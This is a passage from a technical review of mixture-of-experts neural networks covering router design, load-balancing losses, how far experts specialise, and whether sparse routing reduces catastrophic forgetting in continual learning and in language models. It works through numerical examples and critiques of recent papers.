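If expert 2 outputs (4, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is about (2.92, 0.54). Experts 1 and 3 compute nothing. The error from this token changes experts 2 and 4, the router and the rest of the network, but not experts 1 and 3. The two chosen experts learn from the error of their combined output, whereas the competitive loss of 1991 made each expert produce a whole answer.

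Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores before choosing experts, which helped to spread the work among them. Some later models apply the softmax to all the scores and then choose. In the example, that would give experts 1 to 4 shares of 0.14, 0.61, 0.03 and 0.22, and the layer would still choose experts 2 and 4.

The original sparse layer sat between two recurrent layers, which read text one step at a time. Transformers alternate between attention, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, explain that designers usually replace the feed-forward network with a sparse layer because that network accounts for much of the computation and replacing attention would disrupt the transformer's core mechanism. Each sparse layer has its own experts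 and router, so the model routes each token again at every sparse layer.

### More weights for the same computation

Shazeer and colleagues wanted more capacity per unit of computation, not a network that retained old knowledge when its data changed. Their main test used news sentences totalling about 829 million words. They varied the number of experts but always ran four per word, which kept the computation between 8 and 9 million multiplications and additions. The table shows the results in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The weight counts exclude the input and output layers.

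| Experts | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 37.8 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 |

The largest model slightly outperformed the best earlier result (34.7) for the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation. On a larger news corpus, results kept improving up to 65,536 experts and were slightly worse at 131,072.

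Current models use the same principle on a far larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report for an open-weight Chinese model released in July, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion (3.7%) are active for any one token. Each sparse layer uses only 16 of its 896 experts (1.8%) per token, but the active share of the whole model is higher because every token also uses the attention layers and other shared parts. The model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them sparse, so each token involves 92 routing decisions and uses 1,472 experts.

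Adding experts barely changes the computation needed to run such a model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. It now has 688 billion parameters in total, but the number active stayed at 33 billion. All the weights must still be in memory, however, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

### Why routers collapse, and how designers prevent it

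Without correction, a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. As in the early mixtures, a small initial lead tends to grow, because the experts that get more tokens improve faster and are then sent even more. When Shazeer and colleagues trained 256 experts without correction, the busiest handled 17.8 times the average load. The model's perplexity was 39.8, about the same as with 32 balanced experts, so most of the extra capacity was wasted. With balancing, the busiest expert handled 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6.

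The usual correction is an additional loss that penalises uneven use. In the form that became standard after Fedus and colleagues' Switch Transformer (2022), it is proportional to

$$n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of the selections that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave that expert. Suppose a router with four experts always chooses the first two, and its average probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.6, whereas perfectly even use gives 1. Training cannot adjust the counts $f_i$ directly, but it can lower the probabilities of the busy experts until some tokens go elsewhere.

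A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score when the layer chooses experts, and leaves the training loss unchanged. After every training step, the bias rises for underused experts and falls for overused ones. In the example with four experts, expert 4 scored 0.22 for the token and expert 1 scored 0.14. If expert 4 is overloaded and expert 1 underused for 50 steps, and each step moves a bias by 0.001, their adjusted scores become 0.17 and 0.19, so the token goes to expert 1 instead. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes.

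*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) compared these methods on small language models trained first on a mixture of text and then on computer code. In one series with 64 experts per layer, the busiest expert in the model without balancing ended with about seven times its fair share of the load, while 45% of the experts had less than a quarter of theirs. Yet this model predicted text about as well as the balanced ones, with an almost identical perplexity of 3.30, so collapse does not always cause the damage that Shazeer and colleagues saw. Balance still has a practical benefit, because experts often run on different processors and the busiest one can hold up the rest.

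### Why balance pulls against division by subject

Training data contains more text on some subjects than on others. Suppose each token uses one of four experts, and legal text makes up 10% of the data. An expert that handled all the legal text and nothing else would have 10% of the load. In a balanced load each expert has 25%, so this one would have to take on other subjects too. If legal text made up 40% of the data, some of it would have to go to other experts.

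The conflict is worse when the balancing loss is computed over only a few documents at a time. In a batch that contains only mathematics, the loss is lowest when the mathematics is spread over every expert. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that small batches therefore encourage routers to divide up each subject and mix unrelated material within each expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, reach a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which a balancing loss pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. If the tokens all come from mathematical texts, that includes their subject.

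Moving the correction into a bias reduces but does not remove this pressure on the router. Hou and Yurtsever found that the balancing loss made routing depend less on the type of text, while the routers in their bias-based models kept most of their preferences. But the bias can still send a token away from the experts its router prefers. When Hou and Yurtsever trained an existing model further on code, the bias methods balanced it best but also caused slightly more forgetting. They suspect that training on the redirected tokens overwrote specialised experts, but they did not test this.

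### What the experts specialise in

The simplest way to measure specialisation is to count how often each expert handles each kind of token or text. Shazeer and colleagues looked at the words that most strongly activated individual experts in a translation model. One of the 2,048 experts responded to "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "play a leading", another to words about research and innovation, and a third to words about speed. These specialisations are much narrower than a subject, and the first is largely grammatical.

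Studies of the first widely used open models disagreed about how much experts specialise by subject. In 2024 "Mixtral of Experts" reported little division by topic in Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. The same year, the OLMoE paper reported that in OLMoE, a smaller model with 64 experts per layer, some experts received almost all the tokens from certain domains or almost all occurrences of certain vocabulary items. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that Mixtral's weak division came from sparse upcycling, which starts the experts as copies of one trained network. The OLMoE paper noted that the model's balancing loss might have prevented stronger specialisation.

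More recent studies have found that division by subject is weaker than OLMoE's most specialised experts would suggest. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much different subjects rely on the same experts in OLMoE and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped exam questions into nine fields, such as physics and law, and listed the experts with the highest average router weights for each field. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list. If two lists of eight have seven experts in common, the result is 7/9, or 0.78. The average in all three models was about 0.87.

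In each layer, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked highly in nearly every field and received up to 70% of the router's weight. These experts often responded to question words, articles and prepositions, while technical terms went to a scattering of other experts. The researchers highlighted three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite where suppressing the committee in that layer alone reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

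These figures probably overstate how much the fields share. By default, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question, and exam questions in different fields may end similarly. An expert could dominate at that token and still handle an ordinary share of the text overall. The suppression test also lacked a control that suppressed other experts at random. Much of the damage was a rise in the share of questions left unanswered, from 3% to more than a third, so the committee may matter for producing an answer in the right form as well as for getting the answer right.

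Averaging over whole documents avoids the problem of the last token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, used 20 million examples to compare which experts a standard mixture of 128 used for 24 kinds of web document. They scored each pair of kinds from 0, for no experts in common, to 1, for experts used in identical proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6. When the researchers grouped individual tokens by their routing, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were spread across many groups.

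A linear router helps to explain these patterns. In the example with four experts, a token with the vector (1.9, 1.1) would get scores of 0.55, 1.9, −0.8 and 0.95, and would go to the same two experts as (2, 1). Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed in five models that tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Routing therefore reflects whatever the earlier layers have put into the vector, which may be the subject, grammar, style or what the model is about to write. Mathematical texts and general web pages tended to use different experts, but finer distinctions were much less clear. The researchers ran solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 models through three mixtures. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. Since every problem was mathematical,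 this gives little evidence on whether mathematics and law use different experts, but it shows that the way a solution is written can affect routing as much as the problem it solves.

Experts can also specialise in several unrelated things at once. Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable features, to find the 20 that best predicted when each expert would be chosen. They sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, and a random selection would cover about 16.6 groups. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each measured in one late layer, so they were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each.

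Lasy and colleagues think this arrangement may be useful, because topics that seldom appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Some experts do seem to specialise in a broad subject, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a class of such "domain experts". Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that specialisation is hard to measure in models trained on real text, because nobody knows in advance what the right divisions would be.

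### Training groups of experts to match a subject

Removing experts is a more direct test than counting them. If removing one does a lot of harm, the others cannot easily replace it. A stricter test for a modular design is to keep only the experts used most for a subject and see whether the model still works on that subject. Standard mixtures do badly on this test. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that keeping a quarter of the experts lowered their standard model's scores on subject exams by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 15.

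Their alternative, EMO, has 14 billion parameters and uses one billion per token. It has the same architecture as the standard model, including one shared expert that is always active, but is trained differently. For each document, the system averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and forms a pool of the experts with the highest averages. The router then has to select each token's experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts come to match subjects without anyone labelling the data.

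This would conflict with a balancing loss computed on a few documents, which spreads each document's tokens across the experts. The researchers therefore balanced the load over a much larger set of documents, so that different documents could use different experts while the overall load stayed even. They also varied the size of the pool at random, because a model trained with one size worked badly with others.

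EMO lost about one point on the subject exams when it used only a quarter of its experts, and about three when it used an eighth. Its routing groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, and most pairs of document types now had a similarity below 0.4. The full model did about as well as the standard one on a general knowledge test (42.8% against 42.4%) but slightly worse on school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%) and on a set of five tests that required written answers (57.9% against 59.7%). Dividing experts by subject therefore seems possible with a modest loss in performance, at least in a model of this size.

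### Would this specialisation protect old knowledge?

Experts can protect old knowledge only if that knowledge is confined to some of them and training on a new subject mostly uses others. Sparse routing does not guarantee this. Each token changes only a few experts, but a single long document can train nearly all of them. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per layer for each token. If routing were even and independent across tokens, a given expert would have about a one in 800 chance, (7/8)⁵⁰, of being unused after 50 tokens. Kimi K3 is much sparser, but by the same calculation only one expert in six would be unused after 100 tokens, and practically none after 1,000.

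Real routing is less even than this, but specialisation in grammar doesn't help prevent forgetting. When training moves from medical to legal text, prepositions, articles and punctuation still appear, so the experts that handle them keep changing and may adapt to legal prose at the expense of medical prose. Experts that cover several unrelated topics have a different problem. If one expert handles both contract terms and drug names, training on contracts can damage what it has learned about drugs, even if the two rarely appear together. Separate modules were supposed to prevent this interference, but it can still occur within a single module.

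The damage may be smaller than that suggests, because different subjects can use different parts of the same expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that which neurons matter within an expert also depends on the domain. But ordinary training does nothing to confine changes to those neurons, and freezing whole experts would be a crude way to protect them.

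EMO comes closer to the kind of specialisation that could help. If a document's pool contains 32 of the 127 experts available to the router, the other 95 stay unused however long the document is. Training on a new subject could still change experts that hold old knowledge, and it would change the attention layers, the shared expert and the router. Removing experts shows where a model's knowledge is, but not whether that knowledge would survive further training.

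In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min took a group of 32 experts out of EMO, trained the group separately and put it back. The full model improved, though not to the level of the separately trained group. A test of forgetting would measure how well the full model still performs on the other experts' subjects.

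## Why the router can forget: theory and small experiments, 2019 to 2025

In Expert Gate, a new autoencoder could divert images from earlier tasks away from an expert that was still intact. A trained router can also misroute them, because its weights change with every new task.

The earlier example with two tasks and two weights shows how this happens. Task A's input is (1, 1), task B's is (1, 0), and each task has its own module. Suppose the router calculates $g_1x_1 + g_2x_2$ and chooses A's module if the result is positive and B's if it is negative. After task A the router's weights are (1, 1), so A's input scores 2, B's scores 1, and the router sends both to A's module.

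Training on B has to make B's score negative, and because B's second input is zero, it can do this only by lowering $g_1$. At $g_1 = -0.5$ the router handles both tasks correctly, with scores of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. But a softmax router never gives a module a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps lowering $g_1$. Once $g_1$ falls below −1, A's score is negative too. A then goes to B's module, and the squared error on A jumps from 0 to 4, although neither module has changed. Router weights of (−2, 4) would have avoided this forgetting by giving A a score of 2 and B a score of −2.

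Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* that adding an expert can also disturb old routing. Suppose an old input gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, and therefore shares of 73% and 27%. A third expert whose router weights are all zero scores 0, which still gives it 9% of the total. If later training raises its score for this input to 2, its share becomes 42%. The mixture's output for the old input therefore changes even if the old experts are frozen.

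The damage from the router alone can be small. *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a mixture on eight tasks in turn, inside a model that answers questions about images. When the first task was tested with its original experts and the routers from later stages, accuracy fell by 0.8% to 2.1%. A standard mixture whose experts also kept changing lost 10 to 61 percentage points on individual earlier tasks. Retraining the router on the first task did not restore the original accuracy, so much of the forgetting must have been in the experts. The mixture in *SAME* blends the experts' outputs, so a small shift in each expert's share changes the answer only slightly, whereas a router that picks a single expert can switch abruptly from the right one to the wrong one.

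### Fixed rules, familiarity scores and replay for the router

The fixed random keys in Shanahan and colleagues' ensemble cannot be forgotten, but they also cannot adapt to new tasks. Familiarity scores like Expert Gate's are more flexible, because each new task adds an autoencoder without changing the old scores.

These scores can be hard to compare because some autoencoders reconstruct almost everything well. An error of 2 may be normal for one autoencoder's own images, while an error of 1 is unusually high for another's. *COMET* (2026) therefore converts each error into a measure of how typical it is of the expert's training data, compared with a shared reference set. It then runs at most two of the highest-scoring experts.

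Another option is to keep a trained router and use replay only to update it. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) freezes each expert after training but stores a small sample of old data for updating the router. Instead of storing images, Guo and colleagues keep the mean and variance of the router's inputs for each old class. They generate substitute inputs from these and train the router to give each old expert the same share as before and any expert added later a share of zero.

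### A theory of tasks that keep returning

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses a simplified system in which the router can fail even though old tasks keep recurring. In each round, one of $N$ tasks arrives at random. Each task has its own true weights, $w_n$, and the correct outputs are weighted sums of the inputs. A batch has $s$ examples with $d$ inputs each, where $s$ is smaller than $d$, so many sets of weights fit the batch perfectly.

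The router gives every expert a score for the whole batch, adds a little random noise, and selects the expert with the highest total. That expert's weights then move to the nearest set that fits the batch exactly, while the other experts stay unchanged. On average, this update multiplies the squared distance between the expert's weights and the task's true weights by $r = 1 - s/d$.

The router learns from two losses. One is the kind of balancing loss that large sparse mixtures use. The other, the locality loss, is

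$$\sum_m \pi_m \lVert w_t^{(m)} - w_{t-1}^{(m)} \rVert,$$

where $\pi_m$ is the router's probability for expert $m$, and the double bars give the distance that the expert's weights moved in round $t$. If the chosen expert had to change a lot, the loss lowers its probability for similar batches. If it already knew the task, its weights barely move and the loss is close to zero. This encourages the router to keep sending similar tasks to the same expert.

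For comparison, Li and colleagues calculate how a single expert would do. Measuring error as the squared distance from the true weights, they find that its expected error after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{r^T}{N}\sum_{n} \lVert w_n \rVert^2 + \frac{1-r^T}{N^2}\sum_{n \neq n'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose there are two tasks with true weights (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …). Each weight vector has a squared length of 1, and the squared distance between them is 2. The first term is $r^T$. The second sum counts the pair in both orders, which gives 4, so the second term is $1 - r^T$. The total error is 1 however long training lasts. An expert with all its weights at zero, which always predicts zero, would have the same error.

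An expert that has just learned one of two tasks perfectly has an error of 0 on that task and 2 on the other, for an average of 1. With six such tasks, all at right angles to one another, the long-run error rises to 1.67, which is worse than leaving the weights at zero. If each task had its own expert from the start, the errors would shrink towards zero. At $r = 0.4$, five batches would bring a task's error to about 0.01.

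### Why the router has to stop learning

At first the balancing loss dominates. It lowers the score of whichever expert was just chosen and raises the others, so the router eventually chooses every expert. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the experts settle after about $M/\eta$ rounds, where $M$ is the number of experts and $\eta$ is the router's learning rate. If there are more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task. If there are fewer, each settles on a cluster of similar tasks, provided there are enough experts to cover the clusters.

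Once the routing is right, the locality loss almost disappears, but the balancing loss keeps changing the scores. Suppose that for task A, expert 1 scores 1.0 and expert 2 scores 0.6. Each time expert 1 handles a batch from A, the balancing loss might lower its score by 0.02 and raise expert 2's by 0.02. After ten batches both experts score 0.8, and random noise determines which one is chosen. Some of A's batches then go to expert 2 and overwrite what it learned about task B. According to the theory, the gaps between all the experts' scores eventually shrink to about the size of a single training step.

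Li and colleagues therefore permanently stop training the router once the experts have settled and the scores within each group are close. The gaps between groups are still large at that point, so the noise only spreads the work among experts for the same task. The experts can keep learning.

This failure has a different cause from the one in the two-task example, where the router forgot because A stopped arriving. In the theory, A keeps arriving, but the balancing loss gradually removes what made the router favor the right expert. Switching off only the balancing loss might work as well as stopping the router, but the paper does not test this.

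The theory also predicts that once there are enough experts, adding more only delays settling. The proof treats each expert as equally likely to settle on any task or cluster. With three clusters, five experts would leave at least one uncovered about 38% of the time, ten about 5%, and twenty about 0.1%. Going from ten experts to twenty therefore gains little but doubles the time they need to settle.

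### Simulations and image tests

Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds with six tasks in three clusters, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 experts. When the router stopped learning, the error and forgetting of every mixture rose during early exploration and then fell almost to zero. Twenty experts took longer than ten to reach that level and did no better in the end. When the router kept learning, error and forgetting fluctuated widely until the end of the simulation.

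Their measure of forgetting misses some failures because it scores each past round with the expert that handled it at the time, even if the router would now choose a different one. In the two-task example, where both modules stay intact, it would show no forgetting. A bad router affects the measure only after the router has sent an expert the wrong training data.

The researchers then tried the method on real images, using an 18-layer network without pre-training. In the CIFAR-10 test, each of 300 rounds supplied 512 pictures of a single class (aeroplanes, deer, dogs or trucks), and the system had 1, 4 or 12 experts. Mixtures whose router stopped learning again did better than a single network, and better than mixtures whose router kept learning. Similar tests used six classes each from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over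 training.

| System | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| 8 experts, router stopped | 25.5% | 37.6% |
| 8 experts, router still learning | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| 10 experts, router stopped | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| 10 experts, router still learning | 9.1% | 10.3% |

A network that always named the last class it was trained on would be right one time in six, or 16.7%, so the single expert had apparently retained almost nothing. The mixtures did even worse when their routers kept learning. Stopping the router's training roughly doubled or tripled their accuracy, but the best result was still below 40% on only six classes. Two extra experts helped on CIFAR-100 but hurt on Tiny ImageNet, so these tests neither confirm nor refute the prediction about surplus experts.

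### What the proof takes for granted

In the simulation, each of the six tasks returned about 333 times, so the router could try several experts on every task before it stopped exploring. In Split MNIST, each task arrives in one block and never returns. A router that explored for only the first 20 or 40 batches would receive only the first pair of digits in that time, so it would have no second task to distinguish from the first.

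Each task in the theory also has a recognisable signal, a characteristic input that appears once in every batch. The other examples are random noise. In the simulation, one example in six identifies the task. The router can identify the task because it scores the whole batch. It would have no basis for routing one of the other five examples alone, and a deployed system often has to route inputs one at a time.

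Although the experts are linear, the proof simplifies their behaviour further. Under one lemma, which the paper does not prove, an expert's weights do not change when it gets two batches from the same task in a row. This can be false when a batch has fewer examples than the expert has weights. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the first batch has the input (1, 0), an expert that starts at zero moves to (1, 0). A second batch with the input (0, 1) then moves it to (1, 1). The second change is an improvement, so the general conclusion may well still hold, but the claim that experts stop changing after the exploration period is at best approximate.

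A stopped router is most vulnerable when a new kind of task arrives, which cannot happen in the theory because the pool of tasks is fixed. If the new task's signal resembles an old one, the router sends every batch to the old task's expert. That expert is still learning, so it adapts to the new task and loses the old one. With two tasks at right angles, as in the example above, its error on the old task rises from 0 towards 2. If the new signal resembles none of the old ones, all the scores are close to zero and the noise spreads the new task over all the experts, each of which may lose part of what it had learned.

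Familiarity scores at least reveal that a task is new. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) sets each autoencoder's threshold so that 99.9% of its training points count as familiar. If too few points in a new flow count as familiar, the system trains another expert and autoencoder and freezes the old ones. *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) describes a system that marks unfamiliar inputs as unknown when it cannot learn, instead of assigning them to an expert.

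### Choosing modules by how much they have to lose

A router can also choose modules based on what they already hold. Amer and Maul (2019), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Modular Neural Networks by Dynamic Information Balancing*, measured this with Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a module's answers are to small changes in its weights. Their network had two stages of ten modules. At each stage a router chose one module per input, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing modules with low Fisher information.

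Amer and Maul expected this router to forget its earlier choices as its inputs changed, so for each task they trained a small "memory network" to copy the router's decisions from the raw input. At test time these networks replaced the router, and the task label determined which one to use. *Spectral Mixture of Experts for Continual Learning* (2026) similarly pairs a router that learns new tasks with a separate record of how important each expert was in the past.

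The 2019 tests used ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels, the five tasks of Split MNIST, and five pairs of animals photographed by wildlife cameras. The table shows the average error after the last task, with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| System | Shuffled digits | Split MNIST | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
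| Single network | 46.6% | 44.5% | 38.3% |
| Single network with EWC | 3.0% | 38.7% | 34.0% |
| Single network with EWC and an output layer per task | 2.7% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| Balanced modules | 44.6% | 23.0% | 36.7% |
| Balanced modules with EWC | 2.3% | 4.3% | 22.7% |

Balancing by itself did little on the shuffled digits and the wildlife pictures. It does not stop a later task from changing a module that an earlier one relies on, and EWC provided that protection. On Split MNIST, the combination did far better than either method alone. When Amer and Maul replaced the router with random choices but kept EWC, the error on Split MNIST was 33.4%. Consistent routing mattered, but random choices send every task through every module, so the comparison does not show that Fisher information was the right guide. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of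 five settings, chosen on the test data.

*MoB* (Mixture of Bidders; Vyas, 2025) replaces the trained router with an auction. Each expert's bid for a training batch is its current error on that batch plus a penalty based on its total Fisher information. The expert with the lowest bid trains on the batch, with EWC to protect its older knowledge.

The penalty does not depend on the batch, so it works as a fixed handicap for experts that have already learned something. The competitive loss of 1991 had no such penalty. Suppose an experienced expert has a penalty of 1 and an unused one has none. On a familiar batch their errors might be 0.1 and 2.3, so they bid 1.1 and 2.3, and the experienced expert wins with the lower bid. On an unfamiliar batch the experienced expert's error might be 5, which raises its bid to 6, and the unused expert wins.

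Vyas uses an auction in which the winner pays the second-lowest bid, a rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy. But the program computes the bids from a formula, so no expert could bid dishonestly, and the payments play no part in training. Choosing the expert with the lowest bid and leaving out the payments would give the same result.

In the main test, four experts learned the five tasks of Split MNIST.

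| System | Accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 19.8% | 99.8 |
| Mixture with a trained router | 19.5% | 99.3 |
| One network with EWC | 28.0% | 85.8 |
| Experts chosen at random | 46.2% | 11.9 |
| Auction | 88.8% | 11.9 |

The auction was 1.9 times as accurate as random choice, the strongest baseline. Vyas says it was 4.5 times as accurate as the strongest baseline, but that figure compares it with the trained router. The auction and random choice had the same forgetting score, so the auction did better because its experts learned much more to begin with.

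The trained router's 19.5% is about what a system would score if it recognised only the last two digits. Vyas attributes this score to the router forgetting where to send the earlier digits. That is plausible, but a mixture that sent every digit to the same unprotected expert would score the same. Testing the final router with experts saved from earlier tasks, as Xie and colleagues did, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

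The auction rule has no weights and cannot forget, although the bids change whenever the experts do. The larger problem is that calculating an expert's error requires the correct answer, which is available during training but not when the system has to identify a new digit. The paper gives no rule for choosing an expert then, so the system would need another method, such as a familiarity score or a trained router.

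## Forgetting in mixture-of-experts language models, 2023 to 2026

The small mixtures that kept their old skills had built-in protection, such as a router that stopped learning or a penalty on changing an expert's important weights. Large sparse language models normally have neither. But during training each token changes only a few experts, so a sparse model might still forget less than a dense one, in which a token can change nearly every weight.

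It is hard to test fairly whether sparse models forget less than dense ones. A sparse model with as many active parameters as a dense one usually has several times as many in total, so if it forgets less, the reason may be its size and not its routing. If the two models have equal total parameters, the sparse one uses much less computation per token. Researchers can also match the cost of training, and this comparison matters most to a developer with a fixed budget.

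### Continued pretraining

Developers can update a language model by continuing its next-token training on billions of tokens of new text. *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Lifelong-MoE, a sparse model designed for this purpose. It learned from English web pages and Wikipedia, then text in other languages, and finally online conversations. Each sparse layer grew from 16 experts to 28 and then 32, but always used two per token.

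The new experts started from the weights of old ones. The researchers froze the old experts and their rows of router weights, but the attention layers, the dense feed-forward layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) kept changing. To limit the forgetting this could cause, training penalized outputs that differed from those of the model's earlier version. The table compares Lifelong-MoE with a dense model on trivia questions, which rely on the English text, and on translation, which relies on the other languages.

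| System | Questions, after English | Questions, at the end | Translation, after other languages | Translation, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with a penalty on weight changes | 25.2 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| Dense, with 25% replay | 25.2 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Lifelong-MoE | 33.7 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 19.2 |

Lifelong-MoE retained translation far better than the dense versions did. On question answering, it lost 40% of its score, compared with 49% and 44% for the dense versions, but because it started higher, it lost slightly more points than either. It had about as many active parameters as the dense model (1.9 billion against 1.7 billion), but 11 to 22 billion in total. An ordinary sparse model ended with 21.8 on question answering and only 7.0 on translation, so sparse routing alone probably doesn't explain Lifelong-MoE's good translation result.

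Freezing may not explain it either. In a smaller version, adding experts without freezing the old ones gave a final question score of 6.90, and freezing the old experts and their router weights raised it only to 6.98. Freezing may have helped so little because a frozen expert still receives inputs from attention layers that have changed.

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, kept training every part of the model. They compared a dense model of 570 million parameters with four sparse models, each with about as many active parameters but 2 billion in total. Each model trained on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of mostly German text or mostly code. Replayed English made up 40% of the German phase and 30% of the code phase. The table shows the dense model and the sparse model with the lowest loss, which had 31 small experts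 and one shared expert per layer. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity on held-out English text.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| English loss before the change | 2.881 | 2.653 |
| Rise in loss after German | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Rise in loss after code | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Accuracy on English tests before the change | 49.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy after German | 48.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after code | 49.2% | 53.7% |

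Measured by loss, the sparse model forgot less than the dense model, and only about half as much after training on German. Thérien and colleagues think this is probably because it had more parameters in total. On the English tests, however, the sparse model lost about two points after German and after code, while the dense model lost 1.7 and 0.6. The other three sparse models also lost more points than the dense one. They all remained more accurate than the dense model, but these results do not show that routing protects old knowledge.

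Replay made a much larger difference than the choice of architecture. Without it, the sparse model's English loss rose by 1.055 after training on German, 28 times as much as with replay. Its English perplexity rose from about 14 to 41, compared with just under 15 with replay. With replay, the updated sparse model reached 53.6% accuracy, close to the 53.9% of a sparse model trained from scratch on English and German together, and took a third of the computation.

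In models trained with a balancing loss, the load across experts became very uneven when training on German text began. It recovered within 500 training steps, even without replay, where forgetting was most severe. Without replay, the router also changed more of its choices for English text, especially in the early layers. This may have contributed to the forgetting, but the rest of the network was free to change too.

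Two papers from the second half of 2026 differ on how much to interfere with routing. Hou and Yurtsever trained a model further on code, and its routing became unbalanced once the data changed. Correcting the imbalance with biases slightly increased forgetting. *LEGO* attributes forgetting to new training that overwrites the routers. Its method adds experts, steers tokens from the new domain towards them, and limits how far the old experts can drift. Limiting that drift makes sense even if changes to the router cause some of the forgetting, because Xie and colleagues' tests with old experts and later routers suggested that much of the damage was in the experts.

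### Small experts on a frozen model

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, $BA$. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 4, $A$ has four rows and $B$ has four columns, so together they have only 32,768 weights, about 0.2% as many.

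A LoRA-based mixture has several of these pairs, called adapters, and a router that chooses among them for each token. For a frozen layer $F$, the adapted output is

$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) + \frac{\rho}{r}\sum_{i \in S} g_i\, B_i A_i x,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen adapters, $g_i$ is the share of adapter $i$, $r$ is the rank and $\rho$ is a fixed scale. Eight adapters of rank 4 would add 1.6% to the number of weights in the example.

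Removing the adapters restores the original model, because its weights stay frozen. But the adapters store what the model learned from the first fine-tuning task, and training them on a second task can overwrite it.

*Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes science questions, arithmetic and code completion. It tested the language model Qwen3 at two sizes, 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average final score and the backward transfer, both in points.

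| System | Score, 0.6B | Backward transfer, 0.6B | Score, 8B | Backward transfer, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks | 29.5 | −19.0 | 54.0 | −7.3 |
| O-LoRA | 43.4 | −8.1 | 56.7 | −5.4 |
| Baseline mixture | 37.8 | −11.2 | 55.1 | −5.5 |
| Mixture with head-wise routing | 46.7 | −4.5 | 56.9 | −5.1 |

The baseline mixture forgot less than a single adapter but still lost 11.2 points on the smaller model, even though its routing was sparse and spread the work evenly among experts. It also forgot more than O-LoRA, which has no router and keeps the changes for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks.

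### Unlike tokens in the same expert

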